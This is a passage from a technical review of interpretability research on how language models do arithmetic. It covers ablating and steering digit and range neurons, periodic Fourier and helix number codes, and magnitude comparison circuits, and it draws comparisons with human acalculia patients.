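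In a second test, they identified all the patterns that each correctly solved problem fitted, and zeroed the neurons that best matched those patterns together. As a control, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random from patterns that the problem did not fit. Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy much more in all four models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

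This is strong evidence that the labels predict which neurons are necessary for a problem. But the researchers chose a new set of neurons for every problem, so the test did not produce one damaged model that fails in one number range and works in another. The first test used a fixed ablation for each pattern but produced only a partial deficit.

### Swapping one digit of an answer

Baeumel and colleagues divided the neurons by digit position instead. Llama 3 8B writes any number up to 999 as a single token, so it must determine the hundreds, tens and units digits at the same time. To find the units neurons, they gave the model 1,000 additions that involved no carrying and looked for neurons whose activity depended on the pair of units digits. Such a neuron would respond similarly to 157+431 and 237+361, since both require 7+1. They found the neurons for the other positions in the same way.

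They then patched the neurons for one digit position. For example, the model normally answers 578 to "347+231=" and 773 to "261+512=". Copying only the units neurons' activations from the second problem into the first changes the first answer to 573. The hundreds and tens digits still come from 347+231, but the units digit now comes from 1+2.

The table shows how often patching replaced the intended digit and left the other two unchanged. Each percentage comes from 200 pairs of problems. OLMo 2 7B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

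| | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The effect is real but imprecise. Patching the units neurons during addition in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points on average. The probability of the intended answer rose by 31 points, and that of the answer with both the tens and units digits replaced rose by 11. About 30 points went to answers that did not combine digits from the two correct results.

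The three groups of neurons are also very large, together containing about 60% of all MLP neurons in the layers that matter for addition in Llama 3 8B. The results show that the digit positions are at least partly separable, but they don't identify a small component that a researcher could remove to impair one digit.

Carrying seems to depend on something other than the units neurons. When Baeumel and colleagues copied these neurons' activations from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12, into 347+231, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The copied activations changed the units digit to 2 but usually did not make the model carry the 1. A model with damaged units neurons might therefore still carry correctly, and another ablation might impair only carrying. Sums with more digits can require more carries, so a carrying deficit could look like a deficit with large numbers, much as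 a difficulty with borrowing could in Dowker's patient.

Patching swaps a digit without removing the ability to compute it. In the example above, the units neurons still produce a correct digit, but for the wrong problem. Deleting them might leave the first two digits right and make the last one unreliable, giving answers such as 571 or 576. Baeumel and colleagues did not test this.

### Steering sums through digit neurons

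Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, combined deletion with steering (changing activations to produce a chosen answer). They used activation patching to find the 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B that had the largest effect on addition. Zeroing these reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, whereas zeroing 320 random neurons resulted in 92.1%. They did not report whether the damaged model could still subtract or compare numbers, so the result does not establish a selective loss of addition.

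Du and colleagues next looked for neurons tied to one digit at one position in the answer, such as a 6 in the units place. Nikankin and colleagues' matching rule labelled only 66 of the 320. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier figure of 91%, because Du and colleagues considered only patterns in the digits of the result and ignored the other kinds. Instead of using the matching rule, they trained a linear classifier to identify each digit of the answer from the neurons' activations, and ranked the neurons by their weights in the classifier.

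Zeroing up to 50 of the top neurons for a digit sharply reduced accuracy on sums with that digit and only mildly reduced it on others. This selective deficit is stranger than any in the patients described earlier. The damaged model has trouble with sums such as 136, 246 and 386, but is much better at the numbers in between.

To change an answer from 136 to 137, Du and colleagues zeroed the top 50 neurons for a final 6 and set the top 50 neurons for a final 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this method succeeded in 81.4% of cases for the units digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. The rate for the hundreds digit was only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons for each digit.

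Steering is better evidence of a neuron's function than a fall in accuracy, because many kinds of damage can make an answer wrong but few will make it wrong in a chosen way. Steering towards the correct digit also fixed 213 of 388 sums that had a wrong units digit. The researchers had to supply the correct digit, though, so this doesn't mean that the model already had it.

The success rate varied greatly between pairs of digits. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. In general, digits that were 4 or 5 apart were the hardest to exchange. The method was also less effective in other models, with success rates for the units digit of 49.4% in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B.

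Steering the hundreds digit almost never worked for sums below 200, with success rates of 2.3% for sums under 100 and 1.1% for those from 100 to 199. For larger sums, the average success rate was between 29% and 59%, depending on the original digit. The model may handle the leading digit of small sums differently, or the method may have selected the wrong neurons for them. Neither explanation implies a loss of small numbers, since failed steering means only that the model kept its original answer or gave another unintended one.

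### Separating size, digits and tokens

A model's deficit with some numbers could be tied to their size, to one of their digits or to how the model splits them into tokens. A test that covers a narrow range of numbers may not distinguish these possibilities. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 31 that supports results with a 6 in the tens place, including 63, 164, 263 and 464. If a test used only sums below 100, removing this neuron might seem to impair the range from 60 to 69. With sums up to 999, the same errors would recur every hundred.

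Conversely, a neuron that seems selective for a number range can instead be selective for a digit. Baeumel and colleagues describe a neuron for results from 900 to 999, which are the three-digit numbers with a 9 in the hundreds place. They suggest that many pattern neurons belong to larger groups that each handle one digit position. Their evidence is a small survey of neuron activity without ablation, so it does not settle which description is better.

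The table gives invented examples of how to distinguish the three kinds of deficit.

| Deficit tied to | Sums that fail | Sums that survive | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the answer | 131+34=165 | 231+34=265 | Answers with the same last digits but different sizes |
| A digit position | 131+34=165 and 231+34=265, each with the wrong tens digit | None in full, but the other digits are right | Accuracy for each digit separately |
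| Tokenization | 515+12=527 in GPT-J | 505+12=517 in GPT-J | The same sums in a model that splits every number into digits |

GPT-J represents numbers as single tokens only up to about 520, and the Llama 3 models do so up to about 1,000. A deficit that begins at one of these limits would probably come from tokenization, not from the size of the number. Nikankin and colleagues and Du and colleagues avoided this problem by using only numbers and answers that fit into one token, so their results do not cover numbers beyond the limit.

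Tokenization can also change what a digit neuron does. Google's Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, so to begin answering 347+231 it needs only the 5 of 578. Baeumel and colleagues found that at that point, most of its neurons in the relevant layers responded to the hundreds digits. A smaller group responded to the tens for a few layers, perhaps to check for a carry, and none met their criterion for the units. If the same neurons produce each digit in turn, removing them would impair every position, so the model could not show a deficit in the units digit alone.

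None of these ablations has produced a loss like that of the patient CG, who could not deal with numbers above 4 in any task. The closest is the ablation in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that spared only 28 addition neurons in one layer, but its mild effect on larger sums may reflect only their difficulty. Nikankin and colleagues ablated more selectively, removing the neurons for a range of results, but they tested only calculation. A model that could no longer give 165 as the answer to a sum might still read it, copy it and rank it above 120.

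Researchers should also check whether an ablation has changed only how readily the model produces certain numbers. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to choose a number between 1 and 40. Zeroing a single neuron made the model reply 17 in 77% of cases, up from 2%, while it still answered correctly in their original checks of arithmetic, copying and comparison. An ablation that made a model avoid a number could lower its score on sums with that answer, even if the model could still calculate them.

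A deficit with a boundary as sharp as CG's may be hard to produce by removing pattern neurons, because many patterns apply to small and large numbers alike. A neuron for results that end in 6 helps with 6 as well as 236. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* counted how many of the addition neurons that Llama 3 8B uses in several notations respond to each kind of pattern. For ordinary sums, 808 responded to digits in the result, 596 to remainders and only 387 to a range of results, with some neurons in more than one group. Removing every neuron that helps with numbers above 4 would therefore also remove much of the support for smaller numbers.

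## Removing periodic number features

A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 6 is active at regular intervals along the number line. Language models also represent numbers themselves in a similar repeating form, which takes up only a few directions in the residual stream. Researchers can therefore remove information about last digits, or about rough size, without selecting neurons for particular answers. This kind of ablation is a good way to test whether a language model has anything like the human distinction between exact and approximate arithmetic.

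### Numbers as angles

A Fourier feature is a pair of directions that encodes a number as an angle on a circle. If the circle has period $T$, the number $n$ has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

Adding 1 to a number increases its angle by $360/T$ degrees, so two numbers that differ by $T$ have the same position. With period 10, each step is 36°, and 5, 15 and 95 all lie at 180°, so this circle encodes only the last digit. With period 100, each step is 3.6°, so 95 is very close to 94 and exactly opposite 45. With period 2, the sine is always zero, which leaves two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

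Angles are convenient for addition because adding two numbers adds their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their angles add to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add to 342°, the position of 95.

A helix combines such circles with one direction in which the value grows with the number. With a single circle, it is shaped like a spiral staircase, and numbers that differ by $T$ are directly above one another.

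The following example is an illustration, not a measurement from a model. Suppose a model has worked out that the answer is 95 and has circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. It gives each candidate answer $m$ the score

$$S(m) = \sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi(95-m)}{T}$$

Each cosine is 1 if the candidate is at the same point on that circle as 95, and −1 if it is at the opposite point. The table shows the scores of five candidates with the full code and after three ablations.

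| Candidate | Full code | Without 2, 5 and 10 | Without 100 | Without 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4.00 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 94 | 1.12 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| 93 | 1.49 | 0.992 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 85 | 3.81 | 0.809 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| 45 | 2.00 | −1.000 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

With the full code, the closest alternative to 95 is 85, not 94. Without the three short periods, 94 and 93 almost tie with 95, so a little noise could produce an answer that is off by one or two, but 45 is still far behind. Without period 100, every candidate that ends in 5 ties with 95, so the model would get the last digit right but could not determine the size of the answer.

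Removing period 2 alone is a milder ablation. It reduces the lead of the correct answer, 95, over 94 from 2.88 to 0.88, but the lead over 93, which is also odd, stays at 2.51. Periods 5 and 10 still identify the last digit, so 95 keeps the highest score.

The four circles also cannot distinguish numbers that differ by a multiple of 100, because all their periods divide 100. Even with all four intact, 195 would score the same as 95. The model needs something else to tell these numbers apart, such as the linear part of a helix.

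### Filtering frequencies in GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of error in an early ablation experiment, reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They first took GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it solved 99.7% of new problems.

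The researchers then converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the possible answers. When the answer was 108, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, and many other layers gave higher scores to numbers close to 108. A Fourier transform separates such scores into waves with different periods. The researchers called waves with periods of about 10 or less high-frequency, and those with longer periods low-frequency. To remove a group of frequencies, they projected the corresponding directions out of a layer's output, which is the smallest change that eliminates those waves from its scores.

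The table shows the percentage of sums that the model still solved.

| Outputs filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Removing the low frequencies from the MLPs produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing the high frequencies from attention produced errors smaller than 6, so the model kept the approximate size but often got the last digit wrong. Each ablation spares the property that the other damages, which is hard to explain as a general weakening of the model. The double dissociation is between two properties of the same answer rather than two tasks.

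One part of a model can also hide damage to another. Removing the high frequencies from the MLPs lowers the score by less than 2 points if attention still supplies them, but by 51 points if they have already been removed from attention.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network on addition without first training it on text. It reached 94.4% accuracy, had no clear periodic features, and often missed the answer by one. A smaller network, GPT-2 small, reached only 54% when trained this way. With number vectors taken from the version trained on text and kept fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Near misses can therefore occur both when an ablation removes a short-period code and when a model never acquires one. The second case is closer to developmental dyscalculia than to acalculia.

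Any comparison with patients must also allow for the mistakes that intact models make. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers in addition were off by a multiple of 10, as were all of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An ablated model that is often wrong by 10 may just be making its usual mistake more often. Near misses are more informative because they differ from this pattern.

### Removing the whole helix

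*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* tested whether GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B use a helix to add numbers from 0 to 99, without first training them on addition. In GPT-J, the vectors for numbers varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Their position along the direction of greatest variation changed almost linearly from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

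They modelled the vector of a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The nine entries of $B(a)$ are the height and the positions on the four circles. The matrix $C$, which they fitted to the model's activations, converts these into a vector in the residual stream.

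They used patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone does not show this. They ran a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix for the original number, and measured how far the logit of the original answer rose. They repeated this with the original number's real vector, the nine directions in which the activations vary most (the principal components), and a polynomial with a similar number of terms. The table gives the largest rise in any layer of GPT-J.

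| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a/5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| If $x-a=0$, what is $x$? | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix restores 86% of the real vector's effect on addition and 95% on subtraction. The circles alone restore 82% on addition, so the linear part contributes little there. But the helix restores only about two thirds of the effect on multiplication by 1.5 and on the last task, which only requires the model to repeat a number. These tasks probably use information about the number that the helix leaves out.

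When the researchers removed the helix directions from the first number's vector, addition accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the entire vector. This is strong evidence that addition needs those few directions, out of 4,096. But the ablation removes both the number's last digit and its size, so the model has effectively lost one of the numbers in the problem, and its failure is weak evidence about whether it can still add. The helix's weaker results on multiplication and repetition suggest that those abilities might partly survive, but the paper reports this ablation only for addition.

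The paper also describes how GPT-J appears to use the helix. Attention heads copy the two helices to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert this into the answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the angles, but they suspect it resembles the identity $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$. The helix for the sum was less effective in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, so Llama may use additional methods.

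A model could in principle add using only the linear part, but the line would have to be very precise. To test this, the researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, added pairs of points on it, and took the nearest number as the answer. The line fitted almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. Short periods help because neighbouring numbers are far apart on their circles, so small errors in the activations matter less.

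This may explain the intact model's usual mistakes. When GPT-J answered a sum with a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. The researchers found that the final scores usually rose and fell with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the answer also scored highly, as 85 does in the worked example. The mistakes don't seem to come from failing to carry, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than 10.

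Other models encode numbers similarly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model.

Štefánik and colleagues also tried to correct a model's wrong answers by moving its activations towards the periodic pattern for the right answer. In the best cases, this corrected 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. As in the digit steering by Du and colleagues, the researchers supplied the right answer, so these results show only that later layers can use the periodic code for both operations.

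### A rough path and a last-digit path

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's 2024 models, adds 36 and 59. They described its activity with a large set of learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and found two main paths. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses their final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the tens digit right without an explicit carry.

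The two paths can fail separately. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to the negative of its usual value, a stronger intervention than ablation. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of 36 and 59 disrupted the rough path instead. Suppressing the features that combine a final 6 with a final 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

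This result agrees with those for GPT-2-XL, but it comes from a single sum, and not all of the features are periodic. Some respond to sums that begin with particular digits, a pattern that a few circles cannot easily represent.

The model also uses the last-digit path outside explicit arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model predicts the publication year of a journal volume whose number ends in 6, if the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Damage to this path could therefore impair dates and citations as well as sums.

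The model's explanation of its method was misleading. It described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. A model's explanation needs an independent check, as does the patient LEC's account of how she approximated sums.

### Twenty-eight addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Researchers can also remove the neurons that write a periodic code. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, identifies 28 such neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The study began with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. Language models represent the months as points around a circle, but Llama doesn't seem to answer by moving six steps along it.

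To test this, the researchers used distributed alignment search to find the directions that hold the answer to each kind of question. Copying the activation in these directions from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Copying it the other way, from the question about August into an ordinary sum, usually made it answer 14 or 114. The extra 100 fits the blind spot in the worked example, since 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit when it works with months.

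They then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write mainly to the answer directions for addition. If $d$ is the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream and $R$ projects it onto those directions, the neuron's score is

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R\,d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only to the answer directions. A random vector would score about 0.06, because 16 of the 4,096 directions are answer directions. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons exceeded it. Nearly all the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

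Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. Its contribution is like an arrow whose length depends on how active the neuron is. For 18+4, the arrows on the circle with period 10 combine into one that points roughly to 2, though no single arrow has to point there. The arrows on each of the other circles likewise combine into one that points to the position of 22.

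The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after different changes to layer 18. The calendar questions cover one full cycle of months, days or hours.

| | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
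| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 16.3 | 4.2 |

After correction for guessing, the model without these neurons keeps 25% of its accuracy on addition, 34% on weekdays, 39% on months and 52% on hours. The ablation therefore selectively impairs the process of addition, whether or not the problem is a written sum. A patient with the same pattern would have trouble both adding 6+8 and naming the month six months after August. Testing only written arithmetic would miss the trouble with weekdays, months and hours.

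Keeping only the 28 neurons serves as a control. Zeroing the other 14,308 neurons in the layer lowers addition accuracy by just 8 points, with most errors on large sums, so zeroing a random 28 of those would probably do little. Zeroing the original 28 also reduced accuracy from 86% to 48% on questions about 24-hour time that were phrased differently from those used to find the neurons.

Reversing the signs does more harm than zeroing because the neurons' activity swings between positive and negative values. Zeroing removes the neurons' contribution, whereas reversing shifts it by half a period, so with period 10 a signal for a final 5 becomes a signal for a final 0. The model then receives evidence for a wrong answer instead of weaker evidence for the right one.

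Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2. One is active when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other distinguishes sums of two even numbers. When the researchers zeroed only these two neurons at the final position, probability on the month questions moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, such as from February to January and March. This matches the worked example, in which removing the period-2 feature helps 94 much more than 93.

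Two neurons with period 100 matter for ordinary addition but not for the calendar questions, in which the sums are small. Zeroing these neurons might impair addition with large sums without affecting answers to the calendar questions. But neurons with periods 20 and 50 also carry information about a number's size, so the deficit could be slight.

The model can also fail after these neurons have helped it add correctly. In many questions about months that Llama answered incorrectly, it had still computed the right sum. For example, copying its activation from "twenty months after October" into an addition problem could make it output 30. The researchers recovered the correct sum in 63% of such interventions. In these cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which resembles secondary acalculia more than a loss of calculation.

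These neurons don't explain all of Llama's addition. The researchers also steered answers by changing the model's positions on the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and even that didn't work on some questions. Later layers probably use other information. The study covers only addition, so it doesn't show whether the model could still subtract or compare numbers without the 28 neurons.

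### Periodic codes without usable remainders

A repeating pattern in number vectors does not guarantee that a model can use it. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three networks of about 300 million parameters trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text: a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent type of recurrent network) and an LSTM (an older type). All three had number vectors with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The same peaks appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurred in the text, which involves no model.

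The researchers then trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from each network's number vectors. It was right about 87% of the time for the transformer and 80% for Gated DeltaNet. For the LSTM it did no better than chance (10%), even though the LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer did.

Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary for a linear classifier to read a remainder. It is not sufficient, because it depends only on the average vector of the numbers with each remainder. In a simplified version of their construction, the code for a number is the sum of its tens and units digits. Among the numbers from 0 to 99, those ending in 5 have an average code of 9.5, and those ending in 6 average 10.5. The averages differ for every last digit, so there is a peak at period 10. But 95, 86 and 77 all have the code 14, so their last digits can't be recovered from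 it.

A peak is therefore a poor guide to which directions to remove in an ablation study. If removing a periodic pattern has no effect, the model may not have used that pattern and may find the last digit another way.

The readable remainders depend on both the training text and the numeral system. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random from the same overall distribution, the peaks remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. When they separately trained models on long additions written in base 15, those models developed readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

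### Near misses and preserved approximation

Of these ablated models, GPT-2-XL without high frequencies in its attention outputs most closely matches the patient NAU, who had lost exact addition but could still approximate. Its wrong sums were off by less than 6. A random guess between 0 and 520 would come that close only about 2% of the time, so the model had kept information about size.

The match with NAU is only partial, because this model still solved 78% of sums exactly. The evidence also differs, because NAU could judge proposed answers and place numbers on a line, while the model's only task was to produce sums. An ablated model might give near misses for 47+25 but fail to say whether the result is closer to 70 or 90, or it might answer that question correctly even if the sums it produced looked random.

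Human approximation also becomes less precise as numbers get larger. A circle with period 100 doesn't lose precision this way, since each step is 3.6° whether the number is 8 or 88. Researchers could check whether an ablated model's errors grow with the size of the answer. If the errors stay the same size, the model has kept a code for size that works differently from the human sense of quantity, even if its answers look similar to human ones on a small test.

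The short-period features correspond better to written digits than to the memorised number words that the triple-code model associates with exact facts. The base-15 experiment supports this comparison by showing that these features are connected to the numeral system. Without them, a model loses the last digit of any sum, including sums that a person would work out rather than remember.

The opposite ablation, removing low frequencies from the MLPs of GPT-2-XL, has no clear parallel in the patients. The model could then be wrong by 50 or 100 and still get the last digit right. The nearest case is the patient MAR, who could not approximate, but he remembered whole multiplication facts rather than isolated last digits. Models can separate approximate size from the last digit because they compute the two in parallel, which people are not known to do. The digit swaps in Llama 3 8B are another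 example of this separation.

Researchers could use the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to test approximation without exact calculation more directly. Zeroing all of them removes short and long periods together, and accuracy does not measure how close the wrong sums are to the right ones. Researchers could instead zero only the neurons with periods 2, 5 and 10 in one run, and only those with periods 20, 50 and 100 in another. If the periods work as the worked example suggests, removing the short ones should impair exact sums but largely spare the choice between 70 and 90. Removing the long ones should impair that choice but preserve many last digits.

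## Whether magnitude comparison survives

The patient ATH had lost much of her ability to multiply but made no errors when comparing two-digit numbers with 55. A language model would show a similar pattern if an ablation broke its addition but left it able to identify 59 as larger than 36. A literature search found no study that tested comparison in a model after ablating a component it needed for arithmetic. One may exist, but the available evidence comes from separate studies of addition and comparison, mostly in different models.

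Two studies come close to testing whether magnitude comparison survives when arithmetic is impaired. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) examined circuits for ten tasks in five models, but none of the tasks was number comparison. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) covered 46 tasks in six models. It disrupted the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task and tested the model on the others. Disrupting the neurons for a formal reasoning task, such as arithmetic, logic or code, lowered accuracy by an average of 32.0% on other formal tasks and 3.0% on tasks of other kinds.

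If magnitude comparison behaves like a typical formal task, this result is evidence that it does not survive. But the average includes pairs of very similar tasks, such as the same arithmetic in two formats, so it is weak evidence about comparison in particular.

### How Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, give a detailed account of how one model compares numbers. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 28 layers, using prompts such as "The maximum of 36 and 59 is". The intact model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. It reads numbers one digit at a time, so it has the whole number only when it reaches the last digit. For 36 and 59, the main steps are:

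1. By layer 13, the residual stream at the end of 36 has a component along one direction, $u$, that grows with the size of the number.
2. In layer 14, one attention head looks back from the end of 59 to the end of 36, whatever the two numbers are. It copies the size of 36 to the position of 59, where it writes it along a new direction, $v_1$.
3. The residual stream at that position already holds the size of 59 along another direction, $v_2$. Both sizes are now in one place.
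4. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the two sizes, but each neuron works only within a limited range of numbers.
5. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. Their activity is positive if the second number is larger and negative if the first is larger, across the whole range.
6. These neurons write the result along a single direction, and later layers use it to choose the answer.

After step 3, the part of the residual stream that matters for comparison is

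$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are functions that rise with them. The two directions are almost at right angles, so together they span a plane on which every pair of numbers has its own point. Pairs with a larger first number lie on one side of a nearly straight boundary, and pairs with a larger second number lie on the other.

The neurons in layer 14 divide this plane into regions. One neuron compares the numbers only when they fall within a certain range, and another only detects whether they are in a range. These neurons resemble the range neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic, though nobody has shown that any neuron is involved in both comparison and arithmetic.

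The internal states for different numbers also form a curve, as expected if the model used something like a helix. But comparison seems to rely mainly on the straight directions, just as one can tell how high someone has climbed on a spiral staircase without knowing which way they face.

The model compares three numbers in a similar way. At the second and third numbers, it computes whether that number is the largest so far, and an attention head in layer 20 then combines the results.

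### Changing which number the model treats as larger

Hindupur and colleagues tested these steps with activation patching. In one example, they ran the model on 99 and 61, then on 12 and 61, and copied only the component along $u$ from 99 to 12. The model then answered that the maximum of 12 and 61 is 12, rather than 99. The patch had therefore changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number, but the model still took the digits from the current prompt.

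The table shows how often such patches made the model answer with the smaller number. The percentages come from 400 test examples in which the two prompts differed in either the first or the second number.

| Activation copied | First number differed | Second number differed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction $u$, at the first number | 94.0 | not tested |
| Direction $v_1$, from the copying head | 46.0 | 0.0 |
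| Direction $v_2$ | 0.0 | 78.5 |
| The plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 81.0 | 94.0 |
| Everything after layer 14, at the second number | 82.5 | 11.5 |
| The result direction in layer 15 | 100.0 | 65.0 |

The account predicts the zeros, because $v_1$ carries only the first number and $v_2$ only the second. The 11.5% is more surprising, since copying the complete state also copies the plane. In those cases, the model usually got the first digit of the intended answer right (98.5%) but then went wrong, for example answering 30 instead of 33. The complete state also contains information about the digits, which interfered with writing the answer.

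Copying only $v_2$ caused almost no such mixing of digits. It changed which number the model treated as larger while leaving the digits of the answer intact. This is some of the best evidence that size and last digit are separable in a way that could let comparison survive the loss of exact addition. However, patching replaces one number's size with another's, so it does not show what would happen if the last-digit information were missing.

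The numbers in each pair also differed by at least 10 and had different first digits. The intact model can compare 58 and 59, but these experiments do not show how it does so.

Hindupur and colleagues found several of the directions by training a search, which can overfit. One search trained on 16 examples worked on all of them but on only 68.8% of new ones, so they used 128 examples instead. They also identified 12 important neurons, six in each of layers 14 and 15. Holding these neurons at their original values made patching the plane much less effective. But they claim only that the directions are sufficient to change the answer, so the model might still compare numbers in another way if those directions were removed.

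### Comparison in other models

In the best-known earlier study, published in 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien described a comparison circuit in GPT-2. Their prompts gave the year a war started, such as 1732, and stopped after the first two digits of the year it ended, "17", so the next two digits had to be greater than 32. They suspected that GPT-2's orderly number representations helped it make the comparison, but their experiments could not establish this.

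*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined the same task and found a circuit of 18 components. Attention heads carry the 32 to the final position, and MLPs in later layers contribute most to the answer. Attention heads and MLPs have similar roles in addition, but the two tasks may use different components. The 18-component circuit shared only three components with the circuit for the IOI task and four with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects.

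*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also found limited sharing among a group of tasks that included comparison. The circuit for one task typically reproduced only about 14% of the model's normal behaviour on another. This low overlap is some evidence that comparison could survive damage to arithmetic, but the other tasks named are less similar to number comparison than addition is.

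Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, tested whether six models compare numbers in the same way. They asked questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and patched activations from a version with the numbers swapped. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching one attention head in layer 24 restored 37% of the difference between "Yes" and "No", and patching another restored 20%. The answer became clearly visible in the residual stream only after that layer. The other three Qwen models followed a similar pattern.

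In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, the answer was visible before the most important heads acted. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that comparison is more widely distributed in these models. The early appearance of the answer is stronger evidence for this contrast than their scores for individual heads, which support it only weakly. The top two heads restored 23% and 9% of the difference in Llama, compared with 22% and 13% in Qwen2.5-7B.

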